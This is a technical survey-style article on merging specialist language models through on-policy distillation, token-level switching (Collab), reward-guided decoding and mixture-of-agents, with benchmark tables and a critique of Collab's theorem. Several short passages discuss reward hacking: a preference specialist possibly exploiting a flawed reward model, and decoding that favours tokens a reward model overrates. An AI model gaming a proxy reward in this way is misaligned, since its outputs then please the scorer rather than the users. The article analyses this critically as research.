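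The maths score also recovered with more training. It was 57.7 after the full sequence of code, maths, question answering and writing, and another 135 steps of maths raised it to 66.0. No other domain lost more than 0.6 points. The resulting policy averaged 66.4 across the four domains, slightly above the 65.6 from mixed training.

The quick recovery is only weak evidence that the maths ability was still there, because relearning was not much faster than learning. The original maths stage had taken just 180 steps to make a somewhat smaller gain. Restoring the units gives better evidence, because it involved no further training. That repair changed a tenth of the network and recovered at least half of the maths accuracy lost in training on question answering.

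## Training specialists and merging them into one model

Developers can avoid interference between domains during reinforcement learning by training a separate specialist for each one. They usually still want to release a single model, so they have to combine the specialists' skills. Some combine the specialists' weights, and others train a new model on the specialists' answers. In 2026 many turned to multi-teacher on-policy distillation, in which the new model writes its own answers and the specialists correct them token by token. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with mixed training, which combines the tasks' rewards instead of the specialists' behaviour.

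### How a student learns from several specialists

In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) start with one model that has had supervised training in every domain. They copy it once per domain and train each copy with reinforcement learning, using whatever reward suits the domain. These specialists become the teachers and stay fixed from then on. Another copy of the starting model becomes the student, which repeatedly goes through four steps.

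1. The student answers a prompt.
2. The prompt's domain label selects one teacher, such as the maths specialist for a maths problem.
3. The teacher processes the student's answer and calculates, at each position, the probability it would have given to every possible next token.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss is the average reverse KL divergence along the answer:

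$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\sum_{v}\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{d(x)}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the student, $\pi_{d(x)}$ is the teacher for the prompt's domain, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. "Reverse" means the student's probabilities weight the average, so the loss is high where the student gives high probability to a token that has very low probability under the teacher.

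As an invented example, suppose the student has written "7 × 8 =" and only three tokens can follow.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | log(teacher/student) | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 0.60 | 0.90 | +0.41 | −0.24 |
| 54 | 0.30 | 0.06 | −1.61 | +0.48 |
| 63 | 0.10 | 0.04 | −0.92 | +0.09 |

The divergence is 0.33 nats, and an update that lowers it makes "56" more probable. A version of the method that needs less computation uses only the token the student wrote, with the log ratio as its reward. Writing "54" then gives a reward of −1.61. Averaged over the student's own choices, the reward is −0.33, the negative of the divergence. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead give the whole answer a single score, even if it ran to thousands of tokens.

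If the student writes "54", the teacher also scores everything after it, so the student trains on continuing from its own mistakes. A student that trains only on the specialists' answers gets little of this training, so one error can lead to more.

The loss is zero when the student matches the right specialist on every prompt. If each specialist is the exact solution for its own reward and the prompt reveals the task, that student is the exact solution for every task's reward. Distillation is therefore another way to try to reach the policy that mixed training optimises for directly.

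### DeepSeek-V4 and Solar Open 2

*MOPD-Router* (2026) lists five released models whose developers used the method, including GLM-5, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, the larger with 1.6 trillion parameters. Training for the previous version included a stage of mixed reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek replaced entirely with distillation. It trained specialists in domains such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, each with supervised training and then GRPO. It then distilled more than ten of them into the final student model.

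DeepSeek says it chose distillation because it largely avoids the performance loss that often comes with mixed training or merging weights. The report's account of this stage includes no figures for either alternative, so it is weak evidence of how much distillation improved on them.

DeepSeek also trained specialists to reason at different lengths. The finished models have three modes, from no written reasoning to very long reasoning, and the specialists for each mode had their own length penalty and context window. The response format marks the mode, and the most thorough mode also adds an instruction to the system prompt. One set of weights can therefore reason at three different lengths when something in its input shows which one applies.

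The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Korean developer Upstage used twelve specialist teachers for a model with 250 billion parameters. Three were for reasoning, five were for tools and long tasks, and the other four covered instruction following, human preference, safety and abstention. Upstage first trained the shared model with reinforcement learning on several domains at once, then used the specialists to improve it further.

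During distillation, Upstage routed each prompt to a single teacher and added no other reward. Upstage argues that a specialist's probabilities already contain the reward it was trained on, much as a DPO policy contains an implicit reward. Omitting the reward also requires the student to generate only one answer per prompt, whereas GRPO requires a group of answers. Upstage accepted that this made the student less likely to surpass its teachers.

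Another advantage, according to Upstage, is that the distillation stage has no reward to exploit. But if the human-preference specialist had already learned to exploit a flawed reward model, the student would learn the same behaviour from it. The report's main results compare Solar Open 2 with other developers' models, not with its own specialists or a mixed-trained version, so they don't show how much of each specialist's skill the merged model kept.

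### Comparisons with mixed training

Ma and colleagues made the comparison with Qwen3-30B-A3B in three domains. The table gives the average score in each domain, calculated from the individual tests. The last column shows how much of the specialists' improvement over the starting model each method kept.

| Method | Maths | Instruction following | Software engineering | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
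| Starting model | 50.0 | 63.4 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Matching specialist | 59.2 | 87.0 | 51.2 | 100% |
| Mixed training | 58.2 | 84.8 | 48.8 | 88% |
| One domain after another | 55.2 | 86.5 | 47.8 | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on specialists' answers | 57.5 | 87.2 | 45.8 | 82% |
| Averaged weights | 53.7 | 71.3 | 39.6 | 33% |
| Summed weight changes | 56.7 | 87.0 | 48.8 | 86% |
| On-policy distillation | 58.4 | 85.9 | 50.4 | 94% |

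Averaging three specialists keeps only a third of the change each made to the starting weights, which helps explain why it did much worse than scaling the changes by a larger factor and adding them.

Distillation came first overall, but it beat mixed training by only 0.2 points in maths, 1.1 in instruction following and 1.6 in software engineering. The software engineering lead amounts to eight of the test's 500 tasks, each attempted once. Distillation also needed far fewer training answers, about 30,000 in software engineering compared with at least 150,000 for mixed training. The 30,000 excludes the roughly 150,000 answers used earlier to train the software specialist.

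On-policy distillation lost its lead over mixed training in a more carefully tuned comparison by Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026), *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*. They tested four models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using two sets of three specialists. One set covered maths, instruction following and database queries, and the other covered three kinds of multi-step task. Averaged over the eight combinations of model and specialist set, mixed training kept 98.6 per cent of the specialists' gains and on-policy distillation kept 97.4 per cent.

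Fine-tuning on the specialists' successful answers kept 97.0 per cent. For the 8-billion-parameter model, on-policy distillation took 15 to 23 times as many GPU hours as this fine-tuning, not counting the time to generate the specialists' answers. Xie and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The choice of learning rate alone could change the fine-tuned model's validation score by 11 points. In earlier comparisons without this separate tuning, some of the gains credited to on-policy distillation may have come from better settings.

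Developers may prefer to train specialists even if mixed training scores equally well. Ma and colleagues point out that separate teams can work at the same time, each with its own rewards and settings, and that if a run fails, only one specialist has to be retrained. The method's popularity is therefore not strong evidence that mixed training fails.

Models that aren't specialists can also supply the training data. In Mixture of Agents Alignment (Wang et al., ICML 2025), several open models jointly write answers for fine-tuning one smaller model, then judge pairs of that model's answers for preference training. This raised the win rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard from 19.5 to 48.3 per cent, and the joint answers made better training data than those of GPT-4o alone. The method combined the strengths of several models in one, but much of the gain probably came from learning from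 larger models.

### Where the merged model falls short

The average can hide large differences between domains. In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) merged three specialists into SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, and kept only 36 per cent of the specialists' total gain, compared with 49 per cent for mixed training. In *Beyond Teacher Assignment*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried the same three domains with Qwen3.5 models of three sizes. The table shows average scores for SmolLM3-3B and the largest Qwen model. The Qwen averages were calculated from individual tests.

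| Model | SmolLM3: maths | Code | Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B: maths | Code | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.9 | 17.6 | 41.5 | 60.2 | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Matching specialist | 24.2 | 21.7 | 51.1 | 64.6 | 56.4 | 64.3 |
| Standard distillation | 21.3 | 19.3 | 43.6 | 59.3 | 54.7 | 61.2 |
| Corrected distillation | 22.4 | 21.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 53.9 | 61.6 |

SmolLM3 lost the most performance in instruction following because the answers there were short, averaging 409 tokens compared with about 10,500 in maths and code. The training loss weighted every token equally, so instruction following supplied 20 per cent of the prompts but only 1 per cent of the training signal. Giving each domain a third of the weight raised the instruction-following score from 43.6 to 47.5. The final recipe also gave more weight to domains where the student was still far from its teacher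 and recalculated the feedback after each update.

Gao, Chi and colleagues report that these corrections raised the share of the gain kept from 36 to 83 per cent. But the researchers also changed the batch settings, and the standard method kept about 54 per cent with the new settings. The corrections themselves therefore account for a little under two-thirds of the improvement.

In the Qwen models, the students lost maths skill instead. They kept 14 to 32 per cent of the maths specialist's gain when answers were limited to about 8,000 tokens, and none when that limit was doubled. Li, Jiang and colleagues averaged the loss within each answer first, so short answers counted as much as long ones. The feedback on instruction following also varied far more from token to token, and in the 4-billion-parameter model it supplied 94 per cent of the combined gradient at the start. Scaling each domain's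 feedback by its spread recovered most of the maths gain. Most of the benefit came from reducing the instruction-following feedback, since increasing the maths feedback achieved only about half as much in the 4-billion-parameter model and little in the smallest.

The two studies had opposite problems with the same three domains. A task that calls for short answers can get almost no weight in training or nearly all of it, depending on how the developer averages the loss. Disagreement between teachers seems to matter less. Gao, Chi and colleagues had all three teachers score the same tokens, and the teachers disagreed by more than one nat on only 0.6 per cent of them. Ignoring the tokens with the most disagreement made the student worse.

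A merged model can also lose skills that none of its specialist teachers covered. In experiments by Xie and colleagues, on-policy distillation lowered scores on tests outside the specialists' domains by an average of 2.5 points, and kinds of distillation that need less compute lowered them by 3.3 to 4.0. Mixed training, in which one model trains on everything together, lowered them by 1.1 points, so splitting up the training to avoid interference led to larger losses on average. The losses varied, and the 8-billion-parameter model gained slightly after distillation from the three multi-step specialists.

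### Hard to train or too small

A merged model may perform worse than the specialists for two reasons. The network may have too little capacity, so that no setting of its weights would match the specialists on every task, or such weights may exist but the training method fails to find them. A failed merge doesn't show which reason applies, but a successful one shows that a model of that size has enough capacity for those skills.

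The table shows how much of the specialists' gain a single model kept in each study. The studies calculate this share slightly differently, and the figures for Li, Jiang and colleagues come from their individual test scores.

| Study | Mixed training | Standard on-policy distillation | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 88% | 94% | 99% |
| Gao, Chi and colleagues | 49% | 36% | 83% |
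| Li, Jiang and colleagues, 9B | not tested | 27% | 120% |
| Xie and colleagues, average | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Liang and colleagues | not tested | 30% | 97% |

In every study with a low figure for the standard method, another method did far better in a network of the same size. The 120 per cent figure is for Qwen3.5-9B after fine-tuning on the specialists' written answers. It scored 64.5 in maths, 59.4 in code and 64.2 in instruction following, practically equalling two specialists and beating the third. This training used longer answers than the distillation did, so the comparison is uneven, but the result still shows that one network of that size can hold all three skills. SmolLM3-3B also had enough capacity for its specialists' skills. When Xie and colleagues retuned the distillation, the student averaged 32.6 against the specialists' 32.5, although they chose the settings on the same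 tests they reported.

*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the hardest merge. Its six specialists had gone through large-scale supervised training as well as reinforcement learning and had moved far from the shared starting model. Standard distillation kept 30 per cent of the gain, and fine-tuning on the specialists' correct answers kept 11 per cent. Liang and colleagues then started the student from the average of all the weights and trained it on questions that a specialist could answer and the original student could not. They weighted all teachers equally and added a frozen copy of the averaged model as another teacher to stop the student drifting. With a short final stage for the weakest skill, this method kept 97 per cent of the gain.

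Percentages like these make small differences look large. Liang and colleagues' specialists averaged 73.7 points and the starting model 70.1, so the range from 0 to 100 per cent covers 3.6 points.

Another experiment by Ma and colleagues showed that distillation can fail for reasons other than capacity. When they replaced the maths teacher with a much larger and stronger model from outside the family of specialists, the student's maths score fell from 50.0 to 48.6, and in a second version of the method it fell below 1. The larger model's probabilities differed too much from the student's for its feedback to be useful.

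The best sign of a real capacity limit comes from an experiment in which Xie and colleagues used 8-billion-parameter specialists to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on two sets of domains. Fine-tuning kept 93 and 99 per cent of the gain in the two sets, but lowered other scores by 9 and 15 points. On-policy distillation limited those losses to 2 and 3 points, but kept only 77 and 73 per cent of the gain. No method kept nearly all of the gain while also limiting the losses. The student may have lacked the capacity for both, or it may have lost its other skills because nothing in the training exercised them.

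This evidence partly supports and partly weakens the argument against single agents. Developers who train specialists separately concede that optimising one policy for everything at once can be difficult. But a successful merge produces a single policy that answers on its own and retains nearly everything the specialists learned. The difficulty of joint optimisation is therefore a reason to train models differently, but it does not by itself justify keeping several of them.

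### Domain labels and hidden context

Nearly all of these merges use each prompt's domain label to choose the teacher. According to *MOPD-Router*, most implementations do this. The student never sees the label and has to recognise the domain from the prompt, which is easy when one prompt is an equation and another is a bug report. Li, Jiang and colleagues also tried choosing the teacher from the student's response, and averaging all the teachers' probabilities. Neither was consistently better than using the labels.

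Labels would not help if the prompts themselves looked alike. Suppose that one specialist always tries to answer briefly and another at length, and that users who want either send identical prompts. The student then minimises a weighted sum of its divergences from both teachers. Treating each answer as a single token, the best it can do is

$$\pi \;\propto\; \prod_i \pi_i^{\,w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\exp\!\Big(\sum_i w_i r_i/\beta\Big),$$

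where $w_i$ is the share of prompts that go to specialist $i$ and $r_i$ is the reward on which it trained. The second step assumes that each specialist is the exact solution for its reward. The result is the policy that ordinary alignment would have produced from the pooled reward. In the earlier example of short and long answers, the minority would therefore fare no better than without specialists.

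The domains in these studies are mostly skills, such as maths, code and tool use, which are usually clear from the prompt. DeepSeek also divided some of its specialists by reasoning effort, which is the nearest thing to a difference in style. Gao, Chi and colleagues note that the developers of Kimi K3 defined nine teachers by domain and effort. DeepSeek's user or programmer selects the mode, so the student does not have to infer it. None of these studies trained one specialist to write for patients and another for pharmacologists. Jang and colleagues came closest with their averaged policies, but they too knew each user's preferences in advance.

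## Switching between several aligned models while writing an answer

Collab keeps several trained models and chooses between them at every token. This avoids the further training needed to distil specialists into one model, and the models don't have to share an architecture, as they would if their weights were merged. They can come from different developers, and their training rewards can be unknown. However, the method needs a target reward function that can score an answer to the task at hand.

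### How Collab chooses each token

Controlled decoding with a single model multiplies the reference policy's probability for each possible next token $z$ by $e^{Q(z)/\alpha}$. $Q(z)$ is the expected reward of the finished answer if $z$ comes next, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Mudgal and colleagues train a module to estimate $Q$. Ideally, $Q$ would be the expected reward when a policy already optimal for the target reward writes the rest of the answer, but anyone who had that policy could use it directly. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore use each available model in place of the optimal policy, and repeat four steps.

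1. Every model proposes ten candidates for the next token.
2. For each candidate, the method estimates the target reward of the finished answer if the model that proposed the candidate also wrote the rest.
3. It subtracts a penalty for how far that model's next-token probabilities are from the reference policy's.
4. It adds the candidate with the highest score to the answer, and all the models continue from the new text.

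The score of token $z$ from model $j$, after the text $s$, is

$$J_j(s,z) = Q_j(s,z) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_j(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

In this invented example, a chat model and a pharmacology model are answering the patient, and the target reward favours explanations that a patient can follow. The answer so far is "Don't take them together, because clarithromycin". The table shows two candidates from each model, with $\alpha = 1$ as in the experiments.

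| Model | Candidate | Expected target reward | Penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | "can" | 6.1 | 0.2 | 5.9 |
| Chat | "stops" | 6.4 | 0.2 | 6.2 |
| Pharmacology | "inhibits" | 6.0 | 0.6 | 5.4 |
| Pharmacology | "blocks" | 6.9 | 0.6 | 6.3 |

The method writes "blocks", and may well choose the chat model at the next step. With $\alpha = 2$, it would have written "stops" instead, which would have had the higher score, 6.0 to 5.7.

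Because the penalty is the same for all of a model's candidate tokens, it can affect which model is chosen but not how that model's candidates rank against each other. If the pharmacology model gives one candidate a probability of 90 per cent and another 1 per cent, both receive the same penalty.

The estimates take the most computation. With two models, a 200-token answer needs 4,000 of them. If each estimate required writing out the rest of the answer, the models would generate about 400,000 tokens in total. *FutureBridge* (2026), in which a large model helps a small one to reason, rules out full continuations for this reason and trains a small module to predict their outcome. *Token-Level LLM Collaboration via FusionRoute* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Collab as generating only a few more tokens for each candidate, which takes less computation but shows less of how the answer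 will turn out.

Models that divide text into tokens differently are also awkward to combine, because switching in the middle of a word can leave it malformed. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) switches between a model and its aligned version only at word boundaries, and uses the aligned version to determine when the answer ends.

### What the theorem proves

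Chakraborty and colleagues define the loss of a decoding method as the expected target reward it gives up compared with the best possible policy. According to their theorem, switching loses at most

$$\min_j\Big[\delta_j + \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_j\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho^{*}\,\|\,\rho_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the reward gap between the target reward and model $j$'s training reward. The first divergence is measured over the next token, while the second is measured over whole answers and compares the best possible policy with the reference. The bound is small if at least one model was trained on a reward close to the target. From this, Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that switching "will improve over the best-performing policy" in the set.

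The conclusion doesn't follow, because a single model satisfies a bound that is at least as good. Let $E_*$ and $E_j$ be averages over the answers of the best possible policy and of model $j$, and let $K_*$ and $K_j$ be the two policies' KL divergences from the reference. If model $j$ is the exact solution for its own reward $r_j$, then

$$\begin{aligned}
E_*[r_{\text{target}}] &\le E_*[r_j] + \delta_j,\\
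E_*[r_j] - \beta K_* &\le E_j[r_j] - \beta K_j,\\
E_j[r_j] &\le E_j[r_{\text{target}}] + \delta_j.
\end{aligned}$$

The outer lines use the definition of the reward gap, and the middle one holds because no policy does better than model $j$ on model $j$'s own objective. Adding all three gives

$$E_*[r_{\text{target}}] - E_j[r_{\text{target}}] \le 2\delta_j + \beta\,(K_* - K_j).$$

The reward gap counts twice because the training reward can underrate the best answer and also overrate the model's answer. Each of the two parts of the published proof also contributes one reward gap, but Chakraborty and colleagues include only one in the total. With the second gap restored, their bound for switching is no tighter than the one for the best single model, and it has the extra $\alpha$ term. In any case, comparing two upper bounds on loss can't show which method loses less.

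The missing gap matters. The invented example below has one model, or several copies of it, and three possible answers that all begin with the same word.

| Answer | Target reward | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | 1 | 0.45 |
| First half of the explanation | 0 | 0.50 |
| "Ask your pharmacist" | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The reward gap is 0.55. If $\beta = 0.005$ and the reference policy gives the three answers equal probability, the model is about 22,000 times as likely to stop as to continue after the first half of the explanation. The look-ahead therefore assigns a value of almost zero to starting the explanation and 0.1 to the referral, so the method writes the referral and loses 0.9. This loss exceeds the printed bound at the first word, which is only about 0.56 because the KL terms add less than 0.01, but it is within the corrected bound of 1.1.

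The method never started the explanation because its look-ahead assumes that the same model writes the rest without further help. If it had started, it would have completed the explanation, because at the halfway point it would have compared the two endings by the target reward.

### The guarantee that switching does have

An older theorem comes closer to what Collab needs. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) consider an agent that has several policies, each trained for a different reward, and now faces a new reward. At every step, the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of the old policies. Their generalised policy improvement theorem shows that the agent will then do at least as well as each old policy would alone.

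The chosen action is at least as good as the one the best old policy would take, assuming that policy then finishes the task. At the next step the agent can keep following that policy or switch to a better one, so its expected reward never falls. The agent does strictly better than every old policy if different policies are best at different points.

This supports switching, but only if the value estimates are accurate. If every estimate can be wrong by $\epsilon$, the agent may lose up to $2\epsilon$ at each step. For a 200-token answer with errors of 0.05, the worst-case loss is 20 points, so the guarantee is useless when the models' average rewards differ by one or two points. Collab's penalty weakens the guarantee further, because it can make the method prefer a token with a lower expected reward, and the theorem does not include the penalty.

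Barreto and colleagues also bound the loss relative to the best possible policy, with an explicit factor of 2. A follow-up, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2019), measures the distance between tasks by the largest difference between their rewards, much as Collab does.

In the 2016 paper, Barreto and colleagues raise the objection to their own theorem that evaluating old policies on a new task takes effort that could go into training a better policy. They get round this by storing a prediction of the features each policy will encounter, so that calculating values under a new reward takes only a quick multiplication. Collab has no such shortcut and must generate text to estimate each value.

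Switching can also produce answers far worse than the best one the models could produce together. Xiong and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a router, a component that picks a model for each token. Suppose an answer requires ten choices between two models, and only one sequence of choices leads to a good answer. The router receives the value each token would have if an optimal policy wrote the rest. These values are the same for both models at every choice, because an optimal policy could still reach a good answer with tokens that neither model would write. The router can therefore only choose at random, and it finds the right sequence about once in a thousand attempts.

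Collab uses different values because it looks ahead with the models it has. But this doesn't help if the right sequence alternates between those models, because each look-ahead follows a single model to the end. Both options therefore get equally low values until the final choice, and the chance of success is still only one in 512.

### The reported gains

Chakraborty and colleagues tested Collab in seven set-ups, each with two 7-billion-parameter models. Four used prompts from Nectar, a collection of conversations and questions, and three used HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared Collab with controlled decoding from each model alone, and with a method that samples answers from both models and keeps the one with the highest target reward. All the methods could use the target reward, so the comparison is fairer than one with unguided models.

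GPT-4 rated the answers to 300 prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that Collab won or tied.

| Set-up | Prompts | Against model 1 | Against model 2 | Against best-of-$n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nectar | 70.78 | 67.41 | 68.54 |
| 2 | Nectar | 71.89 | 63.56 | 69.24 |
| 3 | Nectar | 69.38 | 55.10 | 61.22 |
| 4 | Nectar | 60.00 | 65.00 | 66.32 |
| 5 | HH-RLHF | 57.14 | 58.69 | 50.00 |
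| 6 | HH-RLHF | 64.28 | 61.05 | 73.75 |
| 7 | HH-RLHF | 59.42 | 71.92 | 65.00 |

Counting ties as successes inflates Collab's success rate. In the fifth set-up, best-of-$n$ won half of all comparisons outright, so Collab can't have won more often than it lost. Collab's rate, ties included, averages 60.5 per cent against the tougher single model in each set-up. At 60 per cent, it wins more often than it loses only if fewer than 20 per cent of comparisons are ties, and the table doesn't separate ties from wins.

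Each figure has a sampling error of about five or six points either way. Most of these percentages can't result from exactly 300 comparisons, so GPT-4 probably gave no usable rating for some prompts, and the error may be larger. Still, Collab reached at least 50 per cent in all 21 comparisons, so it probably has a modest real advantage.

The other main result is an average reward up to 1.56 times that of the baselines. Collab is designed to maximise this reward, so a gain shows that the search works but not that the answers are better. The ratio also means little, because rewards have no natural zero. If two methods average 1.00 and 1.56, adding 10 points to every answer changes the ratio to 1.05 without changing which answer anyone prefers. Chakraborty and colleagues normalise the rewards before plotting them, and they plot only six of the seven set-ups. The missing one is the third, where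 Collab also did worst against a single model in GPT-4's ratings.

In one example from the Collab paper, switching produces an answer that neither model could write alone. Asked for 10 plus 10 plus 10 minus 30, both models answer −10 when decoded separately, while Collab answers 0 and shows the steps. In another test, switching between two similar models gave a much lower average reward than switching between two dissimilar ones, as the older theorem suggests.

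The experiments do not test the argument that led to the method, because no set-up varies the length or technical level that a task calls for. Chakraborty and colleagues also did not try the simplest alternative, a single model with a description of the target reward in its prompt.

### A test by other researchers

Xiong and colleagues used Collab as a baseline for their own method, FusionRoute. They used three experts from each of two model families and five tests with checkable answers: two in maths, two in programming and one in instruction following. The table shows average accuracy in per cent, calculated from the individual scores.

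| Method | Llama-3, 8B | Gemma-2, 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Maths expert | 42.6 | 39.8 |
| Code expert | 43.0 | 35.0 |
| Instruction expert | 51.2 | 29.0 |
| Best of the experts' full answers | 44.6 | 40.8 |
| Collab | 50.2 | 36.0 |
| One model with further training | 53.4 | 39.4 |
| FusionRoute | 56.6 | 42.6 |
| Matching expert for each test | 57.8 | 44.6 |

In both families, Collab did worse than the best single expert and worse than one model trained on the data used for FusionRoute. The second comparison is uneven, because that model was trained on at least 300,000 examples and Collab uses none. Xiong and colleagues also had a reason to want their own method to win. But the comparison with the best single expert doesn't have the first problem, since the expert had no such training either, and Collab still did worse despite using three models and a reward model.

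FusionRoute trains a language model to pick an expert for each token and to add its own log-probabilities to the expert's, so that it can correct the expert's mistakes. When Xiong and colleagues removed the corrections, accuracy fell on nearly all the tests, although the router alone still beat Collab on most of them. Part of FusionRoute's advantage therefore comes from the trained model helping to write the answer, rather than from switching between experts.

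The last row of the table shows the result if the maths expert answered every maths question, the code expert every programming question and the instruction expert the rest. This arrangement does better than any method that combines models within an answer. For tasks as easy to recognise as these, choosing one expert at the start would be simpler and more accurate than choosing again at each token.

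### The target reward is still a proxy

Switching between models doesn't prevent overoptimisation. In practice, the target reward is a learned reward model, and Collab picks the highest of about 20 estimated scores at every token, so it favours tokens that the reward model overrates. Switching may still protect against flaws in the reward each model was trained on, because if a habit learned from that reward scores poorly on the target reward, Collab will pick another model's candidate.

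Xiong and colleagues report a clear case of such a flaw. In one baseline, each Llama expert wrote a complete answer and a reward model chose one. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, the experts solved 23, 34 and 36 per cent. The chosen answers were correct only 21 per cent of the time, whereas choosing at random would have given about 31 per cent. Poor look-ahead can't be the cause, because the answers were already complete. The reward model tended to score wrong programs above correct ones, and Collab used the same reward model.

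Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, observed overoptimisation in reward-guided decoding from one model, Qwen3-8B, on HH-RLHF prompts. The average reward rose while the answers' win-or-tie rate, as judged by GPT-4, fell below 40 per cent. The same could happen in Collab without showing in its average reward, so Collab's GPT-4 ratings are more informative than its average reward.

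Capping the reward helped, and Wang and colleagues prove that if rewards must lie between 0 and a maximum, the best choice is to give the maximum to every answer above a threshold and 0 to those below it. The threshold depends on the prompt and equals the average true reward that the resulting policy delivers. The cap restricts how far the policy can move from the reference, and the threshold prevents answers from gaining extra reward through extreme scores. The proof assumes that the reward model ranks answers correctly, so the method limits the damage from a bad reward model but can't correct the model's errors.

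*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives conditions under which optimising a proxy reward too strongly at inference time must lower true quality, and a method for choosing how strongly to optimise it. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, combine several reward models and adjust their weights to make the result more robust. Both methods work with a single aligned model, so neither is a reason to prefer several.

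### Blending models instead of switching

Another way to use several aligned models is to multiply their probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. A student learns this same blend from several specialists whose prompts look alike. The blend is the best policy for the weighted sum of the models' rewards if each model is the exact solution for its own reward, with the same reference policy and $\beta$. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general form of this relation to combine models for any weights a user chooses. Unlike Collab, this method needs no reward model while generating an answer. The relation holds for whole answers, so applying it token by token is an approximation.

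*MPAW* (Chen et al., 2025) uses several small models, each aligned with a different aim such as safety or conciseness, to guide a larger model's choice of tokens. This addresses the problem of tasks that need answers of different lengths more directly than Collab's experiments do. The results nearly match those of ordinary fine-tuning for several objectives. A developer who expects new preferences can therefore avoid retraining, but the answers will be no better than those from one policy trained for the purpose.

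### Combining complete answers

Models can also collaborate by each writing a full answer, which another model then combines into one. This method, called mixture-of-agents, needs neither a target reward nor compatible tokens. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) reports that six open models working in three rounds achieved a length-adjusted win rate of 65.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 51.3 per cent for WizardLM-2-8x22B, one of the six. This setup also outperformed GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model.

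But that comparison changes two things at once, since it uses several models and many more answers. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* by replacing the six models' answers with six from WizardLM alone, while keeping the same model to combine them. The win rate was 65.7 per cent, compared with 59.1 per cent for a two-round mixture of six different models. Most of the mixture's gain over a single answer evidently came from having several attempts to draw on.

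The researchers then tried three specialist models, in general knowledge, maths and code. Six answers from the right specialist beat all 13 mixtures on each of the three tests. A mixture should be most useful when nobody knows which specialist suits a question, so they also averaged the results over all three tests without information about each question's source.

| Source of the six answers | Average accuracy |
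|---|---|
| Code specialist only | 59.69 |
| Best mixture: maths and code | 60.04 |
| The right specialist for each question | 62.73 |

Mixing gained a third of a percentage point over the code specialist, while sending each question to the right specialist gained three points with the same number of answers.

Across more than 70 combinations on each test, accuracy rose with both the quality and diversity of the proposed answers, and quality had the larger effect. Adding a weaker model increases diversity but lowers quality. When Li and colleagues started with 30 combined answers from one model on the general knowledge test, adding an equally good second model raised accuracy by about 2 per cent, while adding a weaker one lowered it by more than 1.5 per cent.

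### Several models or one at the same cost

A pair of models usually takes more computation than one, and that computation could have gone into a better single model. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compares a pair with a single model at predicting text, before any alignment. Pooling the predictions of two models with a nominal 300 million parameters each gave better results than a larger model trained on the same amount of data. When the single model instead had 600 million parameters and used the same total training computation as the pair, the difference was too small to detect, with a 95 per cent interval running from slightly worse to slightly better. This result comes from only one pair of small models, and neither the pair nor the single model had been optimised for the comparison.

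*Opti-Q* (2026) compares ways of planning calls to several models under a fixed budget per question, and reports that extra calls can raise the cost without improving accuracy. The best model may also depend on the budget, since the ranking of models in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) changes with the number of tokens they can use. An ideal selector, which picks a model that gets the question right whenever there is one, would gain 3.5 to 27.8 percentage points.

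That is the most favourable figure for using several models, but no real selector can always identify the right answer. Some of the gain may also come from having more attempts rather than different models. If one model answers a question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and its attempts are independent, an ideal selector choosing between two attempts would be right 84 per cent of the time. To attribute the gain to the models' different strengths, a study would have to give the single model the same number of attempts.
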